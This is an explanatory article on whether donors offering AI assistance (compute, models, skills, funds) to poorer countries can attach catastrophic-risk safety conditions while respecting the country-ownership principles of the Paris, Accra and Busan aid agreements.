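# Country Ownership of Aid and Safety Conditions on AI Assistance

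## What AI assistance is and why some want safety conditions on it

Development aid is money, goods or expertise that governments, international bodies and charities give to poorer countries on easier terms than the market offers. Aid officials call the giver the donor and the receiver the partner country. Since the Paris Declaration of 2005, donors have promised to respect country ownership, the principle that the partner country leads its own development policies and donors support them. Donors have recently begun to offer artificial intelligence (AI) assistance, meaning computing power, access to models, data, training or money to help a country use, build or govern AI.

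Some researchers want this help to carry a safety condition, a term that makes the assistance depend on steps to reduce catastrophic risk. They mean very large harm that crosses borders, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, or humans losing control of an AI system. Whether a donor can set such a condition and still keep the promise of country ownership depends a good deal on what the donor provides and what it asks in return.

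### Donors, partner countries and their reasons

The usual donors are the governments of rich countries, the World Bank and other development banks, United Nations agencies and private foundations. The partner countries are low- and middle-income countries, which the World Bank defines as those with a national income of $14,005 or less per person in 2023. Most are in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Donors often give less than they promise. The UN asks rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income. Only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, exceeded that in 2023, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute.

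AI assistance differs from other aid in who controls the goods. Companies own the best models, and most of the companies at the frontier (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) were based in the United States and China when GovAI published its report. The supply of advanced chips depends on a few firms, such as ASML, which makes the machines that print them, and NVIDIA, which designs chips. A government that dislikes the terms on advanced chips therefore has far fewer alternatives than it would if it disliked the terms of a road loan.

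Dennis and colleagues at GovAI sort the reasons for giving AI assistance into three groups. Some donors want growth and better lives in poorer countries. Others want recipients to have technological self-determination, which is a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own needs without undue outside control. A third group wants geopolitical returns, which can mean a bigger market for their own firms, allies against a rival, or more governments that follow common safety standards. Country ownership is closely related to the second motive, while the idea of a safety condition comes mostly from the third. Dennis and colleagues recognize that these motives can conflict, because the power to press a recipient is a drawback for a donor who cares about self-determination but may appeal to one with geopolitical aims.

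### Resources, access and proceeds

The same report divides AI assistance by what the donor provides. A donor can share the resources that go into AI, which are computing power ("compute"), skilled people, data and know-how about training. Compute is the expensive part. The compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra an estimated $191 million. Donors could pool machines and ration their use, as states do for particle physics at CERN, or pay for a developer's chips or cloud time. Whether they provide chips or cloud time matters for conditions, because a donor can cut off cloud time within hours, but chips installed in a data centre in Accra would keep working even if the donor objected.

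One current example of AI assistance with skills is the AI capacity-building network that speakers described at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, 14 countries had nominated institutions to it, including Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Kenya, Rwanda and Vietnam. Member states lead the network, and Saudi Arabia and Kenya were the first to push for it, so it does not fit the usual picture of a northern donor and a southern recipient well.

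Donors can also share access to finished systems. People may use a model through an app, or through an API, which lets their own software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The developer may also publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone with enough compute can run and alter it. Cost is one barrier. In January 2025 a year of ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, cost at least a fifth of average annual income in a low-income country, though the price per unit of use was falling fast. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) cites N-ATLAS, an open-source model from Nigeria that works in several languages, as a good recent example of what shared models could look like. ("Global Majority" is a newer name for roughly the same countries as the Global South.)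 Developers elsewhere can adapt N-ATLAS without needing permission from a US company.

Sharing proceeds means giving away part of the money that AI earns. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, AI companies would promise in advance to donate a share of their profits above some very high threshold. Governments could instead tax AI profits and raise their aid budgets. This form of assistance would give recipients the most freedom, since they could spend the money on clinics as well as chips. But no working programme really does this. OpenAI started out with a cap on investors' returns and a plan to pass the excess to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly preparing to drop the cap. Dennis and colleagues found no other company in the supply chain whose structure obliged it to distribute profits above a threshold.

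The nearest thing from 2025 is the $60 billion fund that the Global AI Summit on Africa resolved to set up, which would pay for AI but has no link to AI's profits. The UN Secretary-General lists it in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report to the General Assembly, and cautions that several such announcements came without a clear source of funds.

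### How wide the gap is

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created the year before, published its first assessment. *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 75 per cent of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters were in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent in the rest of the world. The panel also warned, according to The Next Web (2026), that poorer nations could be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on. Few of these countries have a say in the rules either. GovAI's report cites a UN count of seven major AI governance instruments outside the UN system, of which the G7 countries had joined all seven and 118 countries had joined none.

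According to the Secretary-General's report, 59 per cent of UN member states had no national AI strategy in 2024, and among the least developed countries the figure was 84 per cent. The report sorts countries into five tiers and matches each tier to the kind of finance its members can realistically get.

| Tier | Name | Typical situation | Realistic finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI nascent | Usually no strategy; weak power, connectivity and compute; few experts and little usable data | Domestic revenue, philanthropy, aid |
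| 1 | AI experimenters | Often a strategy; basic compute in universities or ministries; pilots in health, education or farming | Much the same as tier 0 |
| 2 | AI ready | Mid-scale compute such as a national data centre; a strategy in progress; new start-ups | A growing mix of development banks, philanthropy and public-private partnerships |
| 3 | AI-enabled | Wide use of AI in public services and business; national platforms and advanced cloud | The same mix, with more private money |
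| 4 | AI developers | Trains its own large models and leads research | Private equity and debt |

The finance open to tiers 0 and 1 matters most for any argument about conditions. Private investors rarely lend to these countries, so aid is almost their only source of outside money, and their governments are badly placed to refuse a donor's terms. They are also the countries least able to train a dangerous model, which is what worries safety researchers most. According to an estimate in the GovAI report, developers may spend as much as $1 billion on the compute for a single training run by 2027. The United Nations suggests an opening budget of $1 billion to $3 billion for a proposed Global Fund for AI that would lift a whole group of countries out of tier 0.

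In November 2026 the scientific panel followed up with a brief on capacity-building. The summary in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* stresses that countries do not need to build frontier models to gain from AI. Task-specific tools in health and agriculture have already delivered documented benefits. But access alone guarantees little, because systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and users can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. So besides machines, a country needs people and institutions that can test a system in the languages its citizens speak.

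Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that the UN's approach favours private investment, cross-border data flows and the spread of AI into southern markets, and that these threaten to deepen reliance on infrastructure from the Global North. If so, AI assistance can reduce a country's ownership before anyone attaches a condition to it.

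### What a safety condition could require

The mildest demand is usage reporting, in which the partner country or its cloud provider would tell the donor what people do with shared compute. Dennis and colleagues suggest audits and reporting requirements, and note that cloud providers could classify the jobs on their machines to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. A stricter version would build the control into the chip, but in 2025 this still needed a lot of research.

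The security of model weights becomes a concern when a donor hands over a copy of a capable model or pays for a data centre that will hold one. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's limits, and nobody can recall the copy. A donor might therefore ask for strict access controls and outside security checks before any transfer. Or the donor could keep the weights at home and offer only an API, which researchers call structured access. The partner country then doesn't have to secure the weights, but a foreign donor can cut off its access to the model.

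A donor could require evaluators to test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, before it is deployed. But these tests are a weak basis for a contract. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals for AI treaties and found broad agreement that evaluation was an immature science. Small changes in the wording of a test question can shift the results, and the UK government's own AI institute had said that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. A model that can answer biology questions may still be useless to a novice who wants to make a weapon. Given the panel's finding about languages, a donor that accepts English-language tests may also miss weaknesses that matter in the partner country. Requiring local tests could therefore serve the partner country's own interest, provided the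 donor funds them.

Limits on large training runs are easier to write down, because outsiders can detect and count compute. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic, and proposals set a threshold above which a training run needs permission or oversight. These thresholds vary widely. Scholefield and colleagues list treaty proposals at 10^21 operations (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil), 10^23 (Tolga Bilge), 10^24 (Robert Trager and colleagues) and 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI). Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory may build models, and a few add a third above which nobody may.

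The highest threshold is ten thousand times the lowest, so the choice of threshold determines whom the condition affects. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the order of magnitude of a modern data-centre chip, would reach 10^21 operations in under twelve days and 10^25 in a little over three centuries. A limit at the low end would apply to a university group with a single good machine, while a limit at the high end would affect almost no country below tier 4. The drafters also expect to revise the threshold as algorithms improve, since better methods achieve the same ability with less compute. A partner country that agrees to a threshold is therefore, in practice, also agreeing to the later decisions of whoever revises it.

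The broadest demand is that the partner country join an international treaty or coalition with common safety standards, which may bind its laws and companies well beyond the donated chips. Reporting rules and weight security are safeguards in the narrow sense because they mostly restrict the use of what the donor transfers, while treaty membership requires wider policy change.

### The case for attaching one

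Supporters make two arguments that are easy to run together, and they justify different things.

One argument for safety conditions is precaution. Many AI systems are dual-use, so wider access means more people could use them to cause harm. More developers at the frontier may also mean more pressure to skimp on testing. Dennis and colleagues think the damage could in some cases entirely outweigh the benefits of sharing, and that it might fall hardest on poorer countries with less capacity to respond. They conclude that any plan for sharing has to consider safety measures, though they concede that people dispute how likely the worst misuse is. The central warning on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page for its *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in AI's capabilities, which strengthens this argument.

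However, the precautionary argument supports safety conditions only where there is risk. The GovAI paper rates digital infrastructure and narrow applications for farming or health as low-risk and urges donors to start on these at once. The argument therefore doesn't support attaching safety conditions to a project such as a fibre-optic cable.

The other argument treats assistance as an inducement. Every state gains if all follow common safety standards, but each has a reason to leave the burden to others, and a country with a young AI industry may fear that the standards will hold it back. Tying benefits to participation gives states more reason to take part. GovAI's report compares the idea to "Atoms for Peace", the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology alongside efforts to limit its dangers. On this reasoning, the condition need not relate to the item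 given, so a donor could withhold even the cable from a country that does not follow the standards.

The inducement works only if the partner country wants the benefit, cannot easily get it elsewhere and believes the donor will deliver. GovAI's evidence casts some doubt on all three conditions. In early 2025, most of the world could already download free models close to the frontier, and donors' record on the 0.7 per cent target gives poorer countries good reason to distrust their promises. Sharing the wrong thing could also backfire, because a lagging state that gets closer to the leaders may decide the race is worth entering.

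The Oxford group's *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit-sharing as fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Including safety in the definition helps answer the charge that rich countries treat safety as an afterthought, but it also settles by definition whether benefit-sharing should depend on safety, which a partner country might want to dispute. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), both members of the group, had written months earlier in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that AI develops within existing structural imbalances and that rivalry between the United States and China shapes who gets its benefits.

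Writers on treaties go further than either. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit any model above a compute threshold and could order a pause. They count incentives for joining among the processes any such agreement needs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a long international halt to dangerous AI development and suggests that sharing the benefits of existing AI could be part of the deal. It also raises the question of what recourse a weaker country would have if the party that controls AI broke the agreement. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes "controlled cross-border flows" of compute, algorithms and data to developing countries, and AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks.

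All of these are proposals, and no treaty in force trades AI assistance for limits on training or deployment. Governments and companies do enforce narrower restrictions, which nobody designed as aid policy. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, with help from Japan and the Netherlands. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as carrying systemic risk. Leading AI companies have published voluntary safety frameworks. They also choose where to sell, and in January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria.

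Under country ownership, the partner country decides what its development requires and the donor adapts. A safety condition has the donor decide one matter in advance, partly to protect people in other countries who would be harmed if the partner country chose badly. The governments with the least AI capacity had the least say in writing such conditions and would also find it hardest to refuse the assistance.

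## Country ownership in the Paris, Accra and Busan agreements

Donors took up country ownership after a run of disappointing loans. In the 1980s the World Bank lent money to poorer countries on condition that they reformed their economies, a practice known as adjustment lending. *Fostering ownership*, a book chapter on how the idea spread, quotes the Bank's 1998 verdict that about a third of these loans before 1990 failed to bring the expected reforms, and that a key reason was borrowers' lack of commitment to them. Lenders could conclude either that they had pushed the wrong policies and should let borrowers choose, or that the policies were fine and borrowers needed to believe in them more. Both views were called ownership, and the agreements that followed never quite settled which one donors had promised.

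### Paris, 2005

Ministers from donor and partner countries, along with the heads of aid agencies, endorsed the Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness on 2 March 2005. It is a political declaration, so no court enforces it. According to the text that the OECD (2005) keeps among its legal instruments, the signatories count on high-level political support and peer pressure instead. They grouped their promises under five principles:

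- Ownership: partner countries lead their own development policies and co-ordinate the work of donors.
- Alignment (here "aid alignment", to keep it apart from the alignment of AI systems): donors base their support on the partner country's strategies, institutions and procedures.
- Harmonisation: donors share procedures, missions and studies, so that a ministry does not have to satisfy each of them separately.
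- Managing for results: both sides steer by evidence of what the aid achieves.
- Mutual accountability: donors and partner countries answer to each other for their promises.

The Paris Declaration covers ownership in two short paragraphs. In paragraph 14, partner countries promise to lead in writing and carrying out national development strategies through broad consultation, to turn those strategies into programmes with budgets, and to take the lead in co-ordinating aid. In paragraph 15, donors promise to respect that leadership and help strengthen the capacity for it. Ownership therefore includes duties for the partner country. A government that has consulted nobody and has no costed plan hasn't met them, and a donor could easily treat that as a reason to step in.

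The rule on conditions, in paragraph 16 of the Paris Declaration under alignment, is more permissive than the word "ownership" suggests, because it does not forbid donors to set conditions. Donors promise to base their overall support on the partner country's strategy and to draw conditions from that strategy, or from its annual review, "whenever possible". They may add other conditions only when "a sound justification exists", and must do so openly and in close consultation with other donors and stakeholders. They also promise to link their money to a single framework of conditions, or a manageable set of indicators, derived from the strategy.

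A donor could test a safety condition against the Paris Declaration. Suppose it offers a government a data centre and wants the operators to protect the weights of any model stored there. The donor would start with the partner country's own strategy. If the strategy already commits the government to securing such systems, the donor can base the condition on that commitment without conflicting with the Declaration. If the strategy doesn't cover the subject, the donor has to justify the condition, announce it and consult on it. Preventing the theft of a model that could help someone build a weapon is a plausible justification for requiring operators to protect the weights, but a weaker one for requiring the country to join a treaty.

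The donor also has to fit its condition into a single framework shared with other donors. Treaty drafters already disagree widely about where to limit training runs. If three donors each picked a different threshold, the commitment to a single framework would be harder to keep, even if each had a good reason for its choice.

The test has some gaps. Nobody is assigned to decide whether a justification is sound, so the donor judges its own case. The consultation clause mentions other donors and stakeholders but doesn't require the partner government to agree. And most of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024, so the first route, through the country's own strategy, was closed there. A donor that wanted safety conditions in those countries would have to rely on the exception unless it first helped the government write a strategy.

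The signatories also had no way to check whether donors kept the rule. They agreed on twelve indicators with targets for 2010, but none of them counts conditions. The only indicator that paragraph 16 refers to measures the share of aid to governments that appears in the partner country's budget. A donor could score well on it while attaching many conditions of its own.

Two other passages bear on safety conditions. Where donors can't rely on a country's own financial and procurement systems, paragraph 21 lets them add safeguards, provided these strengthen the country's systems rather than undermine them. By the same logic, a donor that wants reports on how people use a data centre should pay for the national regulator to collect them before it sends its own inspectors. In paragraphs 40 and 41, donors and partner countries jointly commit to common procedures for assessing environmental impact,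 including effects on climate change and biodiversity. The drafters evidently thought shared standards on cross-border harm were compatible with ownership, but both sides made that commitment together.

### Accra, 2008

The signatories met again in Accra, Ghana, in September 2008 and agreed on the Accra Agenda for Action, which appears in the OECD's *The Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness and the Accra Agenda for Action* (2008). The Agenda's section on ownership opens by stating, more plainly than anything in the Paris Declaration, that developing countries set their own development policies and carry them out to pursue goals they have chosen.

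Paragraph 25 deals with conditionality, which means making aid depend on the recipient doing or not doing something. The signatories promised to "change the nature" of conditionality, but not to end it. They reaffirmed the Paris rule, including its qualifier "whenever possible", and added that donors and developing countries would agree on a limited set of conditions based on national strategies and jointly assess how well each side kept its commitments. This closes one of the gaps in paragraph 16, because the partner government now has to agree to the conditions. The signatories also agreed that, "beginning now", both sides would regularly publish all conditions linked to payments.

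Publishing the conditions on AI assistance would let citizens of the partner country read what their government had accepted in return for cloud computing time, and let a neighbouring government see whether it was getting worse terms. It would also make a bad justification for a condition harder to defend. At Busan in 2011, the signatories promised to publish the terms and conditions of publicly funded aid, subject to legitimate concerns about commercially sensitive information. A model developer would probably claim that exemption for its contracts.

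The third undertaking in paragraph 25 was to spread good practice, with more emphasis on "results-based conditionality". A donor that follows this approach pays for an outcome, such as a higher vaccination rate, and lets the government choose the policies to achieve it, which supports ownership. The approach suits catastrophic risk poorly, because the desired result is that a rare disaster doesn't happen. After three years without one, a donor can't tell whether the country was careful or lucky. Safety conditions will therefore nearly always require steps such as tests, access controls or reports, which intrude more on how a government runs things.

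In paragraph 13 of the Accra agreement, donors and developing countries promise to design their development policies in ways consistent with their international commitments on gender equality, human rights, disability and environmental sustainability. This gives donors another opening, because a donor that holds a government to a convention it has already joined is in a stronger position than one that brings a new demand. AI safety isn't on that list, and no treaty in force sets limits on AI training or deployment that a donor could point to.

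### Busan, 2011

By the end of the decade a good deal of aid came from countries that had taken little part in writing the rules. China, India and Brazil aided other developing countries while still receiving some aid themselves, and they saw the OECD as a rich countries' club. Getting them to endorse a common text was the main diplomatic aim of the forum in Busan, South Korea, which ran from 29 November to 1 December 2011.

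South Korea sent the Busan outcome document to the United Nations, which published it with the UN Economic and Social Council's *Letter dated 9 March 2012 from the Permanent Representative* (2012). The four shared principles in paragraph 11, which replace the five from Paris, are ownership, a focus on results, inclusive partnerships, and transparency and accountability. Under paragraph 11(a), developing countries own their development priorities, and partnerships "can only succeed if they are led by developing countries", with approaches that suit each country's situation and needs. Aid alignment no longer has its own heading, though the signatories agreed to use partner countries' systems by default. Busan has no counterpart to paragraph 16 of the Paris Declaration. Governments that had endorsed Paris and Accra promised to intensify their efforts to carry out those agreements, while the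 others accepted no rule about conditions.

That gap comes from how the newcomers joined. Brian Atwood, who chaired the OECD's group of donors, the Development Assistance Committee (DAC), gives an insider's account in *Creating a Global Partnership for Effective Development Cooperation* (2012). China's negotiator wanted wording that distinguished South-South cooperation, or aid among developing countries, from North-South aid. When the drafters scattered her wording across the introduction, China withdrew, and the press reported that it would not endorse the result. On the first day of the forum, Brazil accepted the draft. Britain's development secretary happened to be in Beijing and raised the matter there, and that evening China and India offered their own text. Under it, South-South partners would share the goals and principles and would refer to the Busan commitments "on a voluntary basis".

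Australia, Canada and the United States objected to the word "voluntary". They relented after a South Korean diplomat relayed the Chinese delegation's explanation that rich countries had obligations to the South that developing countries did not have to one another. China accepted the shared principles and would take part in the new partnership, but it did not intend to follow the DAC's rules or its monitoring. Negotiators called this arrangement "differential commitments". They had first used "differentiated responsibilities" but dropped it because it came from the climate talks.

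The following year the negotiators put in writing that the new providers were not expected to take part in global monitoring. Atwood and the South Koreans had worried that monitoring would give China, India and Brazil an excuse to leave. The negotiations led to the Global Partnership for Effective Development Co-operation, founded by 162 governments and 52 organisations, according to its *Specific guidance for development partners participating in the Global Partnership monitoring* (2023).

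That breadth has a serious drawback for AI assistance, because the two countries that lead in AI are under different rules. The United States endorsed the Paris Declaration as a donor, so a partner country can judge an American safety condition against paragraph 16. If China attached a condition to a shipment of chips or a hosted model, the partner country could appeal only to a principle that China follows voluntarily. China might say it does not need such a rule, since South-South providers profess not to interfere in other countries' affairs. But an American official could fairly ask why only one of the two leading suppliers should have to justify its terms.

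### Ownership and its neighbours

A partner country owns a policy to the extent that its own institutions decide whether to adopt it and what it contains, and donors support those decisions. People often use "ownership" for similar things too.

Donors align their aid when they base it on the partner country's official strategy, which they can do even if no minister has read it. David Booth of the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, thinks this is where the Paris Declaration went wrong. In *Aid effectiveness*, Booth (2011) argues that alignment gives donors a way to avoid weakening country ownership where it already exists, but has little to offer where political leaders don't aim for development, which he takes to be the usual case in sub-Saharan Africa.

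Sovereignty is a legal status that gives a government the right to accept or reject any offer of aid, even when it is too poor to say no. Booth notes that staff in some donor agencies had confused sovereignty with ownership so thoroughly that they thought it improper to imagine donors having any active role in changing a country's policies. Consent is a single act, a signature on an agreement. A government that signs because it can't get compute anywhere else has consented, but it isn't leading.

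Johnson (2005), in *Country Ownership of Reform Programmes and the Implications for Conditionality*, offers another view, that the essence of ownership is accepting full responsibility for a programme's results. This view is a useful check on donors, because if a safety condition slows down a hospital's diagnostic software and patients suffer, the government will have to answer to them and the donor probably won't.

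Two meanings of ownership remain. A 2008 briefing from Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme distinguishes commitment to policies, however they were chosen, from control over the process and outcome of choosing them. Fraser and Whitfield (2008), in *The Politics of Aid*, trace the first meaning to donors who blamed the failure of their loans on borrowers' lack of belief. A donor who thinks this way measures ownership by how energetically a government carries out the conditions and faces down opposition at home. People who think donors have too much influence favor the second meaning, and ask who started a policy and whether donors paid for it without onerous terms.

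Fraser and Whitfield firmly favor defining ownership as control. Their main objection to the other sense is that it can't be used to tell whose preferences won. To measure control, they propose asking what share of everything a government carries out was decided without considering what donors might want, what share was a compromise, and what share the government accepted reluctantly to get the money.

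They and their colleagues then studied eight African countries, mostly by interviewing politicians and civil servants. Botswana did best. It managed its aid well in the 1960s and 1970s and was no longer dependent on it by the 1980s. Ethiopia and Rwanda kept significant control. Ghana, Mali, Mozambique, Zambia and Tanzania had not substantially challenged donors' dominance. Yet Tanzania was the country donors liked to hold up as a model of ownership, as one would expect if by ownership they meant commitment. In *Negotiating Aid*, a later version of the study, Whitfield and Fraser (2010) argue that the three more successful governments drew more bargaining strength from their economic, political, ideological and institutional circumstances. The interviews took place after the negotiations, and negotiators have reasons to flatter themselves, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any precise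 measurement of control would be.

De Renzio, Whitfield and Bergamaschi (2008) found that many aid officials start out believing in ownership as control but abandon that belief when they disagree with the government about a policy. Fraser and Whitfield similarly found that donors were often willing to give a government more say over aid once it had shown commitment to what the donors wanted.

Willem Buiter, then chief economist of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, thought the term could not be salvaged. In *Country Ownership*, Buiter (2004) finds four things people may mean by it: that the country designed the programme, agrees with its objectives, believes it will work, or carries it out. His deeper objection is that a country contains millions of people with conflicting interests, and someone has to speak for them. He asks what ownership would mean in Uzbekistan beyond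 the agreement of its president. He suspects that "country-owned" often means only that the people who own the country support the programme.

Buiter also notices that speakers confuse the prediction that a programme will fail unless the country owns it with the judgement that it deserves to fail. The prediction is true but, he thinks, not very informative, because a programme needs certain people to act and fails if they don't want to. A safety condition needs only a few such people, since a handful of engineers and officials can guard a data centre. So a donor might get a safety condition to work with very little ownership in the wider population, but that wouldn't settle whether it deserved to work.

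The objection is a good one, and the signatories have partly met it. The Paris agreement includes "broad consultative processes", Accra added a role for parliaments, and Busan adopted the phrase "democratic ownership", partly because civil society groups insisted that ownership should not belong to governments alone. Fraser and Whitfield reply differently. They admit that a government with control may use it badly, but argue that citizens have no hope of controlling policy made abroad. This seems right, but it doesn't help much in a dictatorship, where a foreign condition might be the only check on how the state uses a surveillance system.

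### A plan that the donor wrote

Suppose a small, poor country has no AI strategy. Its digital ministry asks a donor for help, and the donor's consultants write the whole strategy, including requirements to report large training runs and to test models before deployment. The minister reads it, finds it convincing and takes it to cabinet, which adopts it. Officials believe in the rules and would keep enforcing them if the donor left. Does the country own its strategy?

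The government clearly owns the plan in the sense of commitment. The plan meets three of the four meanings of ownership on Buiter's list and fails only on design. Ownership in the sense of control is harder to judge, because the government did none of the things Fraser and Whitfield ask about. It decided nothing without the donor, struck no compromise, and accepted nothing reluctantly. Fraser and Whitfield partly anticipate this problem, since they say that one can only discuss control where the objectives of donor and recipient differ, and these no longer differ once the minister is convinced.

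A country can own a plan it didn't write, much as a family can own a house that an architect designed. Governments copy one another's laws all the time, and under paragraph 15 donors are supposed to help build capacity, which surely includes lending people who can draft. A better test than authorship is what the donor would have done if the cabinet had struck out the duty to report training runs. If the donor would still have supported the rest of the plan, the government had control and used it to say yes. If the donor would have withdrawn the data centre, the government didn't have control, and the minister's sincere support for the duty only happened to match what the donor required.

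| Notion | What it takes | The donor-written plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | The legal right to accept or refuse | Passes |
| Consent | The government agreed | Passes |
| Aid alignment | The donor supports the official strategy | Passes |
| Ownership as commitment | The government believes in the plan and carries it out | Passes |
| Ownership as control | The government could have changed or refused it and kept the donor's support | Depends on what the donor would have done |

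Outsiders can rarely see what the donor would have done if the government had refused. They learn this when a government refuses, and a government that has sincerely come to agree with the donor never does.

Paragraph 16 does not prevent this. Because the cabinet has adopted the plan as the national strategy, the donor can draw its next conditions from it "whenever possible", even though it would be quoting its own words. Booth describes a worse practice as common with poverty reduction strategies. Governments and donors produced these papers through formal dialogue, but ministers often went on doing something else. Donors then matched their aid to the results of what he calls a "largely aid-driven process". In these cases neither side was even sincere, but donors could still report that they were aligning their aid.

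This case is likely to become common, because the governments with no AI strategy are mostly those that lack the experts to write one, and the people most willing to help will often have views about catastrophic risk. A strategy that contains safety terms is therefore weak evidence that the country wanted them.

### What donors delivered

An independent evaluation of the Paris Declaration, published in May 2011, drew on more than 50 studies in 22 partner countries and 18 donor agencies. According to Social Watch's *Aid effectiveness targets have been missed*, the evaluators found that Paris and Accra had helped to build trust and had begun to promote better development results. They judged that ownership had advanced farthest of the five principles. With some striking exceptions, donors had shown less commitment to change than partner countries, and most had made a high level of compliance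 by the partner country a precondition for reforming their own practices. The evaluation may overstate donors' performance, because all the participants were volunteers and the World Bank and the European Commission did not take part directly.

The official survey of the same year, which measured progress in 78 countries and territories against 13 targets for 2010, had worse results. Koenders and Abdel-Malek, who chaired the working party behind the survey, wrote in *Are We Ready to Meet Today's Development Challenges?* (2011) that donors and partner countries together met only one target, and by the narrowest of margins. That target was for donors to co-ordinate half of their technical co-operation, which the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, belittled as a commitment to talk more to each other. According to Social Watch, donors had the main responsibility for nine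 of the targets and met only that one. The OECD's *Aid Effectiveness 2011* (2011) also concluded that partner countries seemed to have gone further than donors in keeping their promises.

The survey and the evaluation measured different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. The survey's indicator for ownership was whether a country had an operational development strategy, and the target was for three-quarters of partner countries to have one. Booth points out that the monitors scored this with a World Bank assessment of each strategy's quality, since measuring ownership itself would have been impossible and controversial. The country in the last section's example would have scored well on this measure.

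The Global Partnership has continued the monitoring since Busan. Its first progress report found virtually no progress since 2010 on untying aid or on using partner countries' systems, according to Development Finance International's *Making Development Cooperation More Effective?*. Countries can spend untied aid on suppliers from anywhere. There was more progress on transparency and on including aid in national budgets. South-South providers did better than traditional donors at putting aid on budget and making it predictable, although nobody had required them to.

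Most of the figures have worsened since then. The latest are from the OECD's *Making Development Co‑operation More Effective Progress Report 2026* (2026), and those on results frameworks (a country's own list of targets for judging its development) are from the OECD's *International development co-operation*.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Aid recorded in partner countries' budgets | 61% (2018) | 41% (2026) |
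| DAC members' bilateral aid that is untied | 82% (2017) | 79% (2024) |
| Bilateral donors' use of country-owned results frameworks | 64% (2011) | 57% (2018) |

The fall in aid on budget is the most serious of these, because a parliament can't supervise money it doesn't see, and parliaments mostly get information about aid only when they ask. Some of the drop may come from a change in who reports. The OECD and UNDP (2019) had data from 86 partner countries and territories for the 2018 round, but only 44 partner governments reported in the round that ended in 2026, which is also worrying. According to the 2026 report, donors make little and declining use of countries' own data and systems, and fewer than two-thirds of them publish their country strategies. By May 2026, however, 22 partner governments had brought donors and others together to act on the findings, and donors at those meetings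 agreed to rely more on national systems and data.

The untied share has hardly moved in over a decade. Atwood gave the same figure, 79 per cent, for the time of Busan, and added that the rules behind it left out technical assistance, food aid and scholarships. A programme to build AI skills in a poor country would mostly provide technical assistance and scholarships. And because so few firms make advanced chips, a government with untied money for compute may still have nobody else to buy from.

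All this happened before or during a steep fall in aid. Ellmers (2026), in *While Official Development Assistance collapses, work on alternatives is too slow*, cites OECD data showing that official aid fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, the largest drop on record. DevelopmentAid's *International aid fell sharply in 2025, says OECD* quotes the DAC's chair, Carsten Staur, blaming "dramatic cuts among the very top donors". According to the Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, the OECD expects a further fall of 6.9 per cent in 2026, which would leave aid about 28 per cent below its 2024 level. Bilateral aid to sub-Saharan Africa is expected to fall faster, by 11.6 per cent.

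The effect of the cuts on ownership is unclear. A donor that pays for less of a country's budget has less to withhold. But a government with two donors left can't play them off against each other as it could with ten, and if one of them offers compute that the government can't afford to buy, the government will find the terms hard to resist. The cuts have also revived interest in the old promises. The UN Development Programme's *Annual Status Report 2025* describes growing momentum for a "2030 Pact" on effective development co-operation.

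### Ownership in the UN's work on AI

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, which China proposed, to strengthen international cooperation on building AI capacity, especially in developing countries. That September world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, which led to the new scientific panel on AI and the Secretary-General's report on paying for AI capacity. Neither the resolution nor the compact is legally binding.

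Country ownership of aid and safety conditions on AI assistance both concern what the UN calls development cooperation. UN DESA (2025), the UN's department for economic and social affairs, defines this as resting on "cooperative relationships that seek to enhance developing country ownership", and lists financial transfers, support for capacity, and the development and transfer of technology among its forms. Nearly all proposed AI assistance fits one of these forms. A government that receives chips or training through a UN programme can therefore say that the help is meant to give it more control over its own policies.

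But that definition gives only an aim, with no procedure for deciding when a donor may add its own terms. A government that objected to a safety condition would have to go back to paragraph 16 and to Accra for something more specific. Those texts would help it against a donor ministry that had endorsed them, but much less against the company that runs the model, since AI developers took no part in Paris, and Busan brought in the private sector on the same basis of differential commitments as China.

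## Kinds of condition and how well imposed conditions have worked

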